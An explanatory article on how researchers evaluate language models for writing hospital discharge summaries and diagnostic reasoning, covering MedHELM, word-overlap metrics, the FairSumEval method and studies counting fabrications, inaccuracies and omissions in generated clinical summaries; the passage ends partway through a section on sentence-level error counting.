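# Evaluating Large Language Models on Clinical Writing and Diagnostic Reasoning

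## Clinical writing and diagnosis as tasks for language models

Researchers evaluate large language models in medicine to learn how well they do work that clinicians otherwise do themselves, and whether the results are good enough to use in patient care. A large language model is a computer program that predicts which word is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of text. Developers train it further on examples of instructions and good answers, after which it can draft a letter, condense a long document or answer a question asked in ordinary language.

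*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a large set of medical tests for language models, notes that clinicians already use these models through public services such as ChatGPT and through tools inside hospital record systems. The two uses that matter most here are writing up a patient's care and diagnosing the patient, both of which depend on the patient's record.

### The record and the discharge summary

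An electronic health record is a hospital's or clinic's digital file on a patient. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2020), the US agency that runs the two big public insurance programs, requires a hospital's record to justify the admission, support the diagnosis and describe how the patient responded to treatment. The file holds a medical history and physical examination, the admitting diagnosis, specialists' findings, every order, nursing notes, medication records, laboratory and radiology reports, vital signs and any complications. Many people write it over several days, in shorthand, and their entries sometimes contradict each other. Researchers who test a model give it part of this file, and that part is called the source record.

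The discharge summary is the document a physician writes when a patient leaves the hospital. Federal rules require it to include only the outcome of the stay, where the patient is going, and the provisions for follow-up care. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has a longer list. According to *Evaluation of an Enhanced Discharge Summary Template*, it covers the reason for the stay, significant findings, treatment, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions for patient and family, and a reconciled list of medications. The same article describes the summary as the main and often the only communication between hospital and outpatient clinicians, and reports that it is frequently missing at the patient's first visit after discharge.

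The next doctor mostly needs a discharge summary to show what changed and what remains to be done. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) cite studies of high-risk patients, including people with heart failure, in which summaries that listed medication changes, pending tests and follow-up plans were associated with lower odds of readmission within 30 days. They turned a guide to writing summaries into a checklist of 46 questions, and a clinician applied it to 50 real summaries from one US hospital. On average, the summaries contained 79 percent of the information on the checklist. One clinician's review of summaries from one hospital is too little evidence for a general figure, but these omissions matter for everything that follows because many studies grade a model's text by its similarity to a physician's.

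Before a patient goes home, nurses use the physician's summary to explain the illness and the plan, so if the summary is vague, their explanation will be vague too. The National Academies describe a two-page form for patients that lists, in everyday words, the reason for the stay, the tests and their results, the purpose of each treatment, and upcoming appointments.

### One patient, from admission to discharge

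A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Physicians build it early, from little information, and revise it as test results arrive.

Mrs. Doyle, 67, comes to the emergency department after two days of breathlessness and a sharp pain in the right side of her chest that gets worse when she breathes in. A surgeon replaced her right knee three weeks ago. She takes amlodipine for high blood pressure and, since the operation, ibuprofen for pain. Her pulse is 112, her temperature 37.9 °C and her oxygen saturation 91 percent. Her right calf is swollen.

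The physician asks how common each condition is in someone like her and how well it explains the findings, and keeps dangerous conditions on the list even when they seem unlikely. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, ranks first because recent surgery and a swollen calf both suggest a clot. Pneumonia ranks second because it would explain the temperature and the pain. A heart attack and heart failure stay on the list mainly because missing either could kill her.

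Test results then narrow the list of possible diagnoses. A normal electrocardiogram and normal troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, make a heart attack unlikely. A clear chest X-ray makes pneumonia and heart failure less likely, but X-rays can miss early pneumonia, so the physician also orders blood cultures. A CT scan of the lung arteries comes next because it will confirm or largely exclude the leading candidate. The scan shows a clot in the right lower lobe and an unexpected 7-millimeter nodule in the left upper lobe.

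Mrs. Doyle starts apixaban, a drug that stops clots from growing, at 10 mg twice a day for seven days, then 5 mg twice a day. Her team stops the ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding when combined with apixaban. On the third day she breathes comfortably without extra oxygen and goes home. Her blood cultures have grown nothing so far, but the final result is due in two days.

The hospital course, the part of Mrs. Doyle's discharge summary that describes her stay, needs only a few sentences. The rest should cover her care after discharge. Her family doctor has to know when the apixaban dose drops, that the ibuprofen has stopped and the amlodipine continues, and that a culture result is pending. The summary should also include requests for a repeat scan of the nodule in six months and a visit at three months to decide whether she still needs apixaban. Mrs. Doyle has to know that she had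 a clot in her lung, that she must not take ibuprofen, and that she must come back at once if she has bleeding or new breathlessness.

A model that drafts a discharge summary has two jobs. It must find facts in the source record, such as a clot or a nodule, and restate them correctly. It must also help plan care, such as a three-month follow-up visit that may not be in any notes until the physician decides on it while writing. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) bases its evaluation on this division. It treats agreement on content that the record supports as a test of summarizing, and agreement on content without identified support as evidence about clinical inference and planning.

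### The range of tasks: MedHELM

Writing discharge summaries and forming differential diagnoses are two of many medical tasks for language models. Bedi, Cui, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) give the fullest catalog of these tasks in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, published in *Nature Medicine*. The group, based mainly at Stanford, drew on an earlier research review and, with a clinician's help, organized its tasks into a taxonomy of 98 tasks under 21 subcategories and five categories. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties checked the taxonomy. They placed 96.7 percent of the subcategories in the intended category, rated the coverage 4.21 out of 5 and sent 107 comments. The revised taxonomy has five categories, 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

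To test models on it, the group assembled 37 benchmarks, each a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, and ran nine models on them. The table gives one example for each category, along with the lowest and highest model scores. Each score is a model's average over all the benchmarks in the category, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Subcategories | Example of a task | How the example is scored | Category scores |
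|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 4 | Calculate an organ-failure score from an intensive-care note | Match with the correct value | 0.63–0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | 4 | Write the hospital course from the rest of a discharge note | Model graders | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | 5 | Write home-care instructions after a procedure | Model graders | 0.76–0.89 |
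| Medical research assistance | 5 | Decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial | Exact match | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 4 | Assign billing codes to a discharge summary | F1 score | 0.53–0.63 |

Slightly different figures circulate from the preprint, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), which had 35 benchmarks and a range of 0.61 to 0.76 for decision support. The other four ranges are the same in both versions. In the preprint's abstract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also cost 40 percent less to run than the top models, compared with 15 percent less in the journal version.

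### Why the scores do not compare

The categories in the table use different measures, so the scores alone cannot show that models write notes better than they handle paperwork. Bedi and colleagues lean towards that conclusion, suggesting that free text suits the models and that administrative work may involve data the models never saw in training. Both ideas are plausible, but the scores alone cannot establish either.

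In all six note-writing benchmarks, three language models each rate a text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity (one benchmark replaces completeness with structure). The final score is the average of the nine ratings. Across the open-ended benchmarks, the three graders' average ratings ranged from 4.74 to 4.97 for clarity and from 3.39 to 3.82 for completeness. Any fluent text therefore gets close to full marks on about a third of its score, and a summary that omits an important finding, such as a nodule, could still score respectably. Fluency doesn't help on the five administrative benchmarks. Four require an exact match with the correct answer. The fifth, on billing codes, uses the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of right codes that the model assigned, so a wrong code gets no credit.

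An average score can hide harmful advice. The documentation for Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* includes a sample task in which a model writes a plain-language discharge summary for the patient, and graders rate it from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness, safety, clarity and conciseness. All five ratings count equally, so a summary with harmful advice, rated 0 for safety and 5 for everything else, would average 4 out of 5.

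Difficulty also varies between benchmarks that use the same scoring rule. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models on the automatically scored part of their suite and found that average scores ranged from about 0.24 on the hardest benchmark, a set of expert-level questions, to 0.83 on the easiest, which covers public health. A score of 0.6 would therefore be well above average on the hardest benchmark but well below average on the easiest.

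Researchers often report a win rate so that they don't have to add, for example, a billing score to a clarity rating. They compare two models on the same benchmark, count which one scores at least as high, and average the results over all pairings. But a win rate depends on the opponents, so win rates against different sets of models don't show which model is better. DeepSeek R1 had a win rate of 0.66 against the eight other models in MedHELM, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same win rate on the automatically scored half of Medmarks, against a much larger and mostly newer field.

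The MedHELM results are also old for this field, since all nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. By February 5, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 led the project's public ranking with a win rate of 0.703, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). The underlying software may soon fall behind too, because Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. The taxonomy goes out of date more slowly than the scores, but 15 of its 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each, too few to support firm conclusions about those kinds of work.

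### Three study designs

Benchmarks are the cheapest way to study a medical model. Running one model through all of MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,850, and anyone with access to the data can repeat the test on newer models. A benchmark can show that one model outscores another on the same items, or that a new version has got worse at something, but not that a physician would accept the output or that a patient would be better off. MedHELM was designed to compare models with one another and leaves tests alongside human experts to later work.

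In a blinded comparison, reviewers rate texts or diagnoses without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. For example, clinicians would score two summaries of Mrs. Doyle's stay, one by her physician and one by a model, for errors and usefulness. The comparison provides a human standard, which most benchmarks lack, and hiding the source keeps reviewers from marking a text down or up because a machine wrote it. However, reviewers can sometimes recognize a model's writing by its style. Samples also tend to be small because expert time is expensive, and reviewers are judging documents that no one will act on.

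In a trial in practice, clinicians use the model during real work. Mrs. Doyle's physician would open a generated draft, correct it and sign it, while colleagues wrote theirs unaided. Researchers could then measure the time spent, the errors left after editing and perhaps readmissions. In the strongest version, researchers assign the model at random, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Only this design can show whether using the model changes care. It tests the model together with its software, its users and their habits, so the cause of a disappointing result is hard to identify. It is also slow, and the hospital may be using a different model by the time the results appear.

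### Confidence intervals and noninferiority

Any study covers only a sample of patients, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Smaller samples give wider intervals. Dasula and colleagues had 11 models fill in their discharge checklist and compared the answers with the clinician's. Gemini 3 Flash's answers matched the clinician's 81.4 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 79.7 to 83.0), and Claude Sonnet 4.5's matched 80.4 percent of the time (78.8 to 82.1). The intervals mostly overlap, so these results are weak evidence that Gemini 3 Flash is the better auditor.

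A draft about as good as the physician's own would be worth having if it saved an hour, so the model often doesn't need to be better. In that case, researchers choose a noninferiority margin, the largest shortfall they will accept, and they should choose it before seeing any data. The model is considered noninferior if the whole confidence interval for the difference between model and physician falls on the acceptable side of the margin.

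Suppose reviewers find a serious error in 20 of 200 physician-written summaries (10 percent) and in 22 of 200 generated ones (11 percent), and the noninferiority margin is 5 percentage points. The difference is 1 point, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 points in the model's favor to 7 points against it. Because 7 points exceeds the margin, the study has not shown noninferiority. With 2,000 summaries in each group and the same error rates, the interval would run from about 1 point in the model's favor to 3 points against it, which would show noninferiority. Investigators could truthfully report "no significant difference" in both studies, because both intervals include zero, but only the larger study rules out a gap beyond the margin. The choice of margin deserves as much suspicion as the result. If the investigators in the smaller study had chosen a margin of 8 points,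 the same data would have shown noninferiority.

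## Comparing a generated summary with the physician's version and with the record

Researchers usually grade a generated discharge summary by measuring how closely it agrees with the reference summary, the one the patient's physician wrote. They can also measure how much of the generated text the source record supports. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a model drafts Mrs. Doyle's summary from her notes and leaves out the three-month visit about apixaban, which her physician decided on only while writing the reference. The omission lowers the draft's agreement with the reference, yet the record may support every statement in the draft. If a draft instead repeats the physician's mistake about a dose, it agrees with the reference on that point but contradicts the record.

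Most published scores measure agreement. Archives already hold physicians' summaries in large numbers, and a program can compare two texts in an instant.

### Word overlap and embeddings

ROUGE-L, a common score for summaries, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed (the longest common subsequence). Recall is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is its length divided by the number of words in the generated text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the recall version of ROUGE-L. Many papers combine recall and precision in an F1 score: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

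Take two one-line summaries for Mrs. Doyle:

- Reference: "She should not take ibuprofen with apixaban."
- Generated: "She should take ibuprofen with apixaban."

The reference has seven words and the generated line has six, all in the reference and in the same order. Recall is 6/7, or 0.86, precision is 6/6, and F1 is 0.92 out of a possible 1. But following the generated line would put her at risk of a serious bleed. A safe alternative, "Avoid ibuprofen while on apixaban," shares only two words with the reference and has an F1 of 0.33.

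BLEU, which comes from machine translation, does no better. It combines the shares of the generated text's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and it penalizes texts shorter than the reference. The dangerous line scores about 0.51, and the safe one scores 0 because none of its word pairs occur in the reference. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes both failures, high scores for opposite meanings and low scores for paraphrases, and adds that scrambled, unintelligible sentences can also score well. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.47 for ROUGE and 0.31 for BLEU.

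*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact word matches with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its context, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the generated text and averages the similarities to get recall, then does the same in the other direction for precision. "Avoid" can therefore get partial credit for "should not take." On the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, the score followed human judgments more closely than earlier scores did. Negation is still a problem, because one missing "not" hardly changes an average over many well-matched words. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which BERTScore and a related measure gave high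 similarity to sentences and their negations.

Some recent work still relies on these scores alone. Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained the same model twice to write discharge instructions, once with a 21-word prompt and once with a 587-word prompt, and compared the results with 3,621 physician-written texts. The long prompt raised ROUGE-L from 8.6 to 26.5 percent and BERTScore from 78.9 to 87.1 percent. But the researchers based that prompt on the usual content and order of the hospital's own instructions, so some of the gain may be closer imitation of that format. One of their figures also looks wrong. The score for matching word pairs (45.8 percent) is higher than the one for single words (42.7 percent), although every matching pair consists of two matching words.

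### "Discharge Me!"

The best-known contest built on these scores was "Discharge Me!", described in *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Teams received data on 109,168 hospital stays that began in the emergency department and had to generate two sections of each discharge summary, the hospital course and the patient instructions. Sixteen teams made 211 submissions. The organizers averaged eight automatic scores, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, over 250 hidden cases. The winner, WisPerMed, scored 0.332 overall and 0.308 on ROUGE-L.

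Six clinicians then reviewed the six best systems, and their overall ranking matched the automatic one exactly. This match supports the automatic scores less than it seems to, because both rankings used the physician's text as the standard. The clinicians saw that text beside the generated one and judged completeness by whether the generated text captured its important content. The rankings also don't match within sections. The team in third place overall came last of the six on the hospital course and first on the patient instructions. When the clinicians rated each text as a whole against the physician's on a scale from 1 to 5, every team averaged below 3 on both sections.

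The contest task was also easier than writing a summary from the record. Apart from the discharge summary itself, the data contained little more than radiology reports, presenting complaints and diagnosis codes. Several leading teams gave their models the other sections of the same summary, in which a physician had already selected and condensed much of the relevant information. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of those sections may not exist yet when a physician starts writing. The models, several with about 7 billion parameters, are now outdated.

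### What is wrong with the reference

A physician's summary is an imperfect standard. *What's in a Summary?* (2021) calls the hospital course a "silver-standard" reference and cites an earlier review in which 65 percent of discharge summaries omitted pending tests and between 2 and 43 percent lacked a follow-up plan. Summaries can also contain errors. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* compared 90 summaries from three Canadian teaching hospitals with the patients' charts and found inaccurate medication information in about one in three.

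Physicians' summaries also include information that is not in the notes. In an example from *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), a physician's summary reports that a patient received two cough medicines, one with codeine. The most relevant passages in the notes mention an occasional cough but neither medicine. A model working from those notes could match the physician's summary only by inventing a prescription. Training a model on such pairs of notes and summaries also teaches it to add information that is not in the notes.

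Some developers therefore rely less on ROUGE and BLEU. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) treats them as a coarse reference and gives more weight to human review of the links between the summary and passages in the notes.

### FairSumEval

In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much of a discharge summary the clinical notes support. They took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, and had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and the medically trained Med42-v2-70B, summarize each admission from its notes. The notes supported only 18.8 percent of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries, compared with 65.4 percent of the facts in Llama's summaries and 63.5 percent in Med42's. A model that reproduced every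 supported fact in the physicians' summaries and nothing else would therefore recover less than a fifth of the facts in them.

Their method, FairSumEval, has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, splits the physician's summary and the generated summary into single facts. "The scan showed a clot in the right lower lobe and a nodule in the left upper lobe" becomes two facts. The prompt tells the model to keep negations, numbers and dates.
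2. The same model checks each fact against the notes that the summarizing model received. A fact has support only if the notes state or unambiguously paraphrase every meaningful detail, and the checker must copy out the passage. Clinical plausibility does not count.
3. The checker looks for each fact in the other summary. It compares the physician's facts with the whole generated text, and the generated facts with the whole of the physician's text.
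4. A program sorts the facts by the two answers into an outcome map.

In Mrs. Doyle's case, the clot would be a supported match. If the generated text left out the nodule, that would be a supported fact found only in the physician's version. The three-month visit would also appear only there, but without support. Her pulse on arrival might be a supported fact found only in the generated version. These are the counts for Llama over all 200 admissions:

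| Fact | Support in the notes | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| In the physician's summary, also in the generated one | 2,091 | 516 |
| In the physician's summary only | 4,210 | 26,705 |
| In the generated summary, also in the physician's | 3,240 | 946 |
| In the generated summary only | 3,574 | 2,657 |

The paper's label for everything in the second row is "omissions," although a model cannot omit a visit that its notes never contained. A conventional score mixes the two columns. FairSumEval keeps them apart and computes a separate overlap for each, the Soft IoU (intersection over union):

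Soft IoU = M / (R + G − M)

R is the number of facts in the physician's summary, G is the number in the generated summary, and M is the average of the two match counts. There are two match counts because the checker extracts facts from each summary separately, and one broad statement in the physician's summary can cover several narrower ones in the generated summary.

For Llama's supported facts, R is 6,301, G is 6,814, and M is (2,091 + 3,240) / 2, or 2,665.5. The score is 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5), or 0.255. For comparison, two lists of equal length that share 40 percent of their facts would score 0.25. The same calculation for Llama's unsupported facts gives 0.024. Dua and colleagues report averages over admissions instead of pooled results, and Llama's averages are 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for unsupported facts.

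A score of 0.255 leaves plenty of room for improvement. Llama's summaries contained only a third of the physicians' supported facts, although all of those facts were in the notes it was given. The summaries also contained 3,574 supported facts that the physicians had left out. Some of these may be useful and others clutter, but FairSumEval doesn't measure usefulness, since a match shows only that the physician chose the same fact.

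The older scores, ROUGE-L and BLEU, tracked overlap with the physician's summary more closely on unsupported facts than on supported ones. Across admissions, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and Llama's overlap was 0.10 for supported facts, close to no relation, and 0.49 for unsupported facts. BLEU showed the same pattern (0.04 and 0.43), and so did both scores for Med42. In these data, a summary with a higher ROUGE-L had mostly come closer to the physician's on content that the model could not have found in the record.

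### How far the 18.8 percent figure holds

The figure depends heavily on the database. MIMIC-III covers intensive care and, according to *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), lacks notes from other hospital units and from outpatient clinics. If a patient spends two days in intensive care and then eight on an ordinary ward, the discharge summary covers all ten days, but the database may hold notes for only the first two. According to *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), the only notes sure to be available besides the discharge summary are those from intensive care, radiology and heart tests. Researchers use MIMIC-III despite these gaps, and *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) calls it the only viable public dataset for the task.

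Dua and colleagues narrowed the evidence further by leaving out laboratory tables and medication orders, which a physician would consult for a large part of any summary. Their models could read only about 5,650 tokens (word fragments) of notes per patient, so for 86 of the 200 admissions the researchers kept the earliest notes and dropped the rest. To check whether this truncation explained the low support, they looked at the 114 admissions whose notes fitted in full. Support was even lower there, at 14.3 percent, which rules out truncation as the main cause. But admissions whose notes fit usually have few notes on file, so we would also expect this result if missing notes were the cause.

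A study with fuller records found much more support for the summaries' content. In *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022) tried to trace 772 short segments from 24 discharge summaries at five Japanese hospitals, and found 61 percent of the content in the inpatient records. The share they could not trace ranged from 23 percent at one hospital to 60 percent at another, which they attributed to differences between record systems. The sample is small, and the study's automatic first step accepted segments on partial word overlap, which is far more lenient than FairSumEval.

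Even within MIMIC-III, the share of a summary that counts as supported depends on how strict the test is. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* looked only at the hospital course, the part of the summary closest to the notes. It found 60 percent of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests somewhere in the source, and counted 41 percent of sentences as supported. FairSumEval covers the entire discharge summary and rejects a fact if one detail is missing. The 18.8 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a typical discharge summary a model could find in a hospital's files.

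Ando and colleagues also looked for the source of the content they could not trace. Most of it came from the patient's earlier records (43 percent) or from referral letters (18 percent). Only 11 percent, or about 4 percent of all the content, came from no document and presumably reflected the physician's memory or reasoning. If American summaries are similar, much of FairSumEval's right-hand column consists of facts in files that nobody gave the model, so a low overlap there is poor evidence that a model cannot plan care. Dua and colleagues accept that their labels cannot separate clinical judgment from missing documents.

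A second reason for doubt is that a language model checks whether the record supports each fact. Five clinicians reviewed 20 of its decisions and agreed with 19, but with so small a sample the true agreement rate could be as low as 76 percent. A larger audit used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check 797 facts. Claude found support for 14 percent of the facts that the checker had marked as unsupported, and rejected 10 percent of those marked as supported. If those rates hold for physicians' facts and Claude is right each time, the true support rate for physicians is about 28 percent instead of 18.8. The same correction puts Llama's rate near 64 percent, so the gap narrows but remains wide.

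The outcome map also suggests that the checker is too strict. Llama saw only the notes, yet it wrote 946 facts that appeared in the physician's summary and for which the checker found no support in the notes. Llama may have inferred some of them correctly, but in other cases the checker probably missed the supporting passage or rejected a fact over a small detail. Physicians also find these decisions hard. When Chung and colleagues had physicians judge whether single claims had support in MIMIC-III notes, the physicians agreed with one another 88.5 percent of the time on model-written text and 73.3 percent on physician-written text.

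The summarizing models, Llama-3.3 and Med42-v2, date from 2024, and the limit on input came from Med42. Two models from 2025, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, gave similar results, with 59 and 68 percent of facts supported and overlaps of 0.239 and 0.249. Current models can read far longer records and would probably recover more than a third of the supported facts, so the 65 percent and the 0.255 apply only to the models tested. A better model would not change the share of physicians' facts that a given set of notes supports, so the central objection still holds: a score for agreement with the reference partly measures what the researchers put in the model's input.

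### Checking a summary against the needs of the next clinician

FairSumEval gives every fact the same weight, although a pending blood culture matters more to Mrs. Doyle's family doctor than her pulse on arrival. Facts that the next doctor must act on are also a small minority. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) used MIMIC-III discharge notes in which experts marked follow-up actions such as appointments, tests and medication changes. Only 1,771 of 15,591 test sentences, or 11 percent, contained such an action, so a summary could lose all of them and still keep almost nine-tenths of its sentences.

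CareTransition-Audit, the checklist that Dasula and colleagues published in April 2026, is used to check whether a summary contains what a safe handover needs. It doesn't use the reference or the record. Six of its 46 questions concern medication, including whether each change has a reason and whether there is a plan for restarting drugs that the team stopped. Three concern follow-up, including which pending results someone must chase. The possible answers are yes, no or unclear, plus "not applicable" for some questions. A summary with the words "ibuprofen stopped" would pass the question on medication changes. To pass the one on restarting, it would also have to tell Mrs. Doyle's doctor whether she may take ibuprofen again once she finishes apixaban.

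Nearly all the gaps that the study's clinician found in physicians' summaries were missing information rather than vague wording, since only 38 of the 2,300 answers were "unclear." Dasula and colleagues break down only those 38 answers by question, so the published results don't show which items the summaries most often lacked. Of the 38, eleven concerned how well the patient managed before admission, which a doctor needs to know to judge recovery. Nine concerned medication details, including four about plans for restarting a drug.

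All 11 models that filled in the same checklist rated the summaries lower than the clinician did, with averages from 54.9 to 74.2 percent compared with the clinician's 79 percent. A hospital that used these models would therefore spend time on gaps that do not exist. The models also handled vague passages badly. Of the 38 answers that the clinician marked as unclear, Gemini 3 Flash marked 20 as yes and 17 as no, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 15 as yes and 20 as no.

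The checklist also has limitations. It gives a discharge date as much weight as a pending result, and Dasula and colleagues have applied it only to summaries that physicians wrote. Anyone who used it on generated drafts would also have to check them against the record, because a draft with an invented follow-up appointment would pass.

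## Fabrications, inaccuracies and omissions

To catch an invented appointment, a reviewer has to compare the draft with the source record and classify whatever is wrong. There are three categories of error:

- A fabrication is a statement that the source record does not support.
- An inaccuracy misreports something that the record does contain.
- An omission is clinically relevant information in the record that the draft leaves out.

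Many papers call fabrications hallucinations, and some also use that word for inaccuracies. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. An error is an inaccuracy if the correct value appears in the source and a fabrication if it doesn't. A draft that puts Mrs. Doyle's nodule at 9 millimeters is inaccurate, because the CT report gives 7. A draft that mentions an appointment nobody arranged contains a fabrication.

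### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose none of Mrs. Doyle's notes mentions warning signs, but the draft tells her to come back if she has bleeding. Any physician would agree with the advice, but it is still a fabrication because nobody wrote it down. Williams and colleagues counted such advice as an error even though they often found it appropriate. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, distinguishes what a clinician observed, inferred and verified, and argues that an unverified statement is not necessarily false. The strict rule seems harsh for standard advice but makes more sense for events. If a draft reports a sensible but unbooked visit to a blood specialist, the family doctor will assume that someone booked it.

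Shorthand can make an error hard to classify. If an old note lists "MS" for mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), the draft might expand it to multiple sclerosis. The correct diagnosis is in the source, so the error is an inaccuracy. But a reviewer who searches the record for multiple sclerosis will find nothing and may call it a fabrication. Another may add an omission because the draft leaves out the valve disease. One misread abbreviation can therefore count as one error or two, depending on the study's rules.

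An error involving a stopped medicine is harder to catch. Mrs. Doyle's admission note lists ibuprofen, and a later note records that her team stopped it. If a draft copies ibuprofen into her discharge medications, a checker that accepts any matching passage will pass it because the admission note appears to support it. It is an inaccuracy because the later note contradicts it. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) gives outdated information as one reason not to use the whole record as the standard. The problem is worse if only the medication orders show the change and the model never received them, because the draft is then dangerous even though it agrees with its source.

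In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 Belgian clinicians each reviewed 30 generated summaries of Dutch discharge letters. The medication section had the most fabrications and the least agreement among clinicians.

### What counts as missing

Mrs. Doyle's normal troponin belongs in her summary because it helped rule out a heart attack, but a normal sodium level probably doesn't. Both are normal results in the same record, so deciding whether an omission is an error requires judging the result's relevance.

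Reviewers look for fabrications by checking whether the record supports each statement in the draft. They can't find omissions the same way, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the record. Someone has to decide what the summary should include, and studies differ in who decides and when.

Williams and colleagues let the reviewers decide what counted as an omission as they read. They marked five summaries for leaving out normal examination findings, such as the absence of fever, and one for leaving out a normal troponin. One reviewer recorded a missing positive drug test as an omission but noted that it was "not extremely relevant." Before they settled their differences, the reviewers agreed less often about omissions than about the other errors.

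*MedFactEval* has clinicians choose the key facts before anyone grades the text. If they choose eight facts for Mrs. Doyle and the draft contains seven, the draft has one omission, and any grader can repeat the count. However, facts outside the list don't affect the score, so a poor list gives a precise but misleading result. In the Belgian study, the model's instructions specified the sections and items each summary needed, and reviewers checked those items one by one, but missing information was still the most common error.

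How to fix a gap also depends on its cause. In a pilot with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the medical reference service epocrates reports rates of 25 percent for missing information, 20 percent for factual mistakes and only 2 percent for made-up content. Some of the missing items were events that happened after the software had written its overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the notes, so a better model could not have included them. Others were details the model had treated as unimportant, which are omissions in the strict sense.

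### Errors in emergency department summaries

Williams and colleagues applied the three categories to 100 visits, chosen at random from about 202,000 to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. All the patients had gone home rather than being admitted. The June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarized the emergency physician's note for every visit, under instructions to add nothing that was not in the note. Two emergency medicine residents then independently checked ten parts of each summary, from the presenting complaint to the plan.

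| Error | GPT-3.5 summaries affected | GPT-4 summaries affected | Errors in GPT-4 summaries | Mean potential harm, GPT-4 (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% | 10 | 0.70 |
| Fabrication | 64% | 42% | 48 | 0.42 |
| Omission | 50% | 47% | 64 | 0.67 |
| Any error | 90% | 67% | 122 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 cut inaccuracies by almost three-quarters compared with GPT-3.5 but hardly reduced omissions. The result for omissions is less disappointing given that GPT-4's summaries were shorter, with a median of 235 words compared with 370 for GPT-3.5.

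Fabrications were most common in the plan and in the section for other events during the visit, and four of the ten inaccuracies were also in the plan. Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20 percent of GPT-4 summaries) and the history of the complaint (10 percent). A physician with little time to check a draft from these models should therefore have looked mainly for false statements in the plan and missing findings in the physical examination.

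The 42 percent figure for fabrications partly reflects how the notes were prepared. Before the study, software had removed identifying details from the notes, sometimes along with clinical words, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 fabrications came from filling in the blanks. A hospital using the original notes would not have those blanks. Another 11 fabrications were outpatient visits to specialists that nobody had arranged, and 10 were warnings or instructions absent from the note. When Williams and colleagues excluded the filled-in blanks and the unwritten follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33 to 47 percent, but more than half still contained an error. They decided on this exclusion after seeing the results, and it is generous to GPT-4, since a reference to a nonexistent neurology visit could mislead the next doctor.

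The task was also easy. Each summary had a single source (median length about 800 words), and the researchers left out the longest notes because GPT-3.5 could not process them. A model summarizing Mrs. Doyle's three-day stay would have to reconcile many notes. The models are more than three years old, so the percentages describe 2023 technology, though the counting method is less dated.

### Counting errors sentence by sentence

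*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used a finer unit of analysis. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations in 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts and a different prompt or sequence of steps. This gave 450 pairs of transcript and note.

Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two assigned to each pair of transcript and note. They checked every sentence of the note for evidence in the transcript and counted any sentence without evidence as a hallucination. Then they marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician resolved disagreements.

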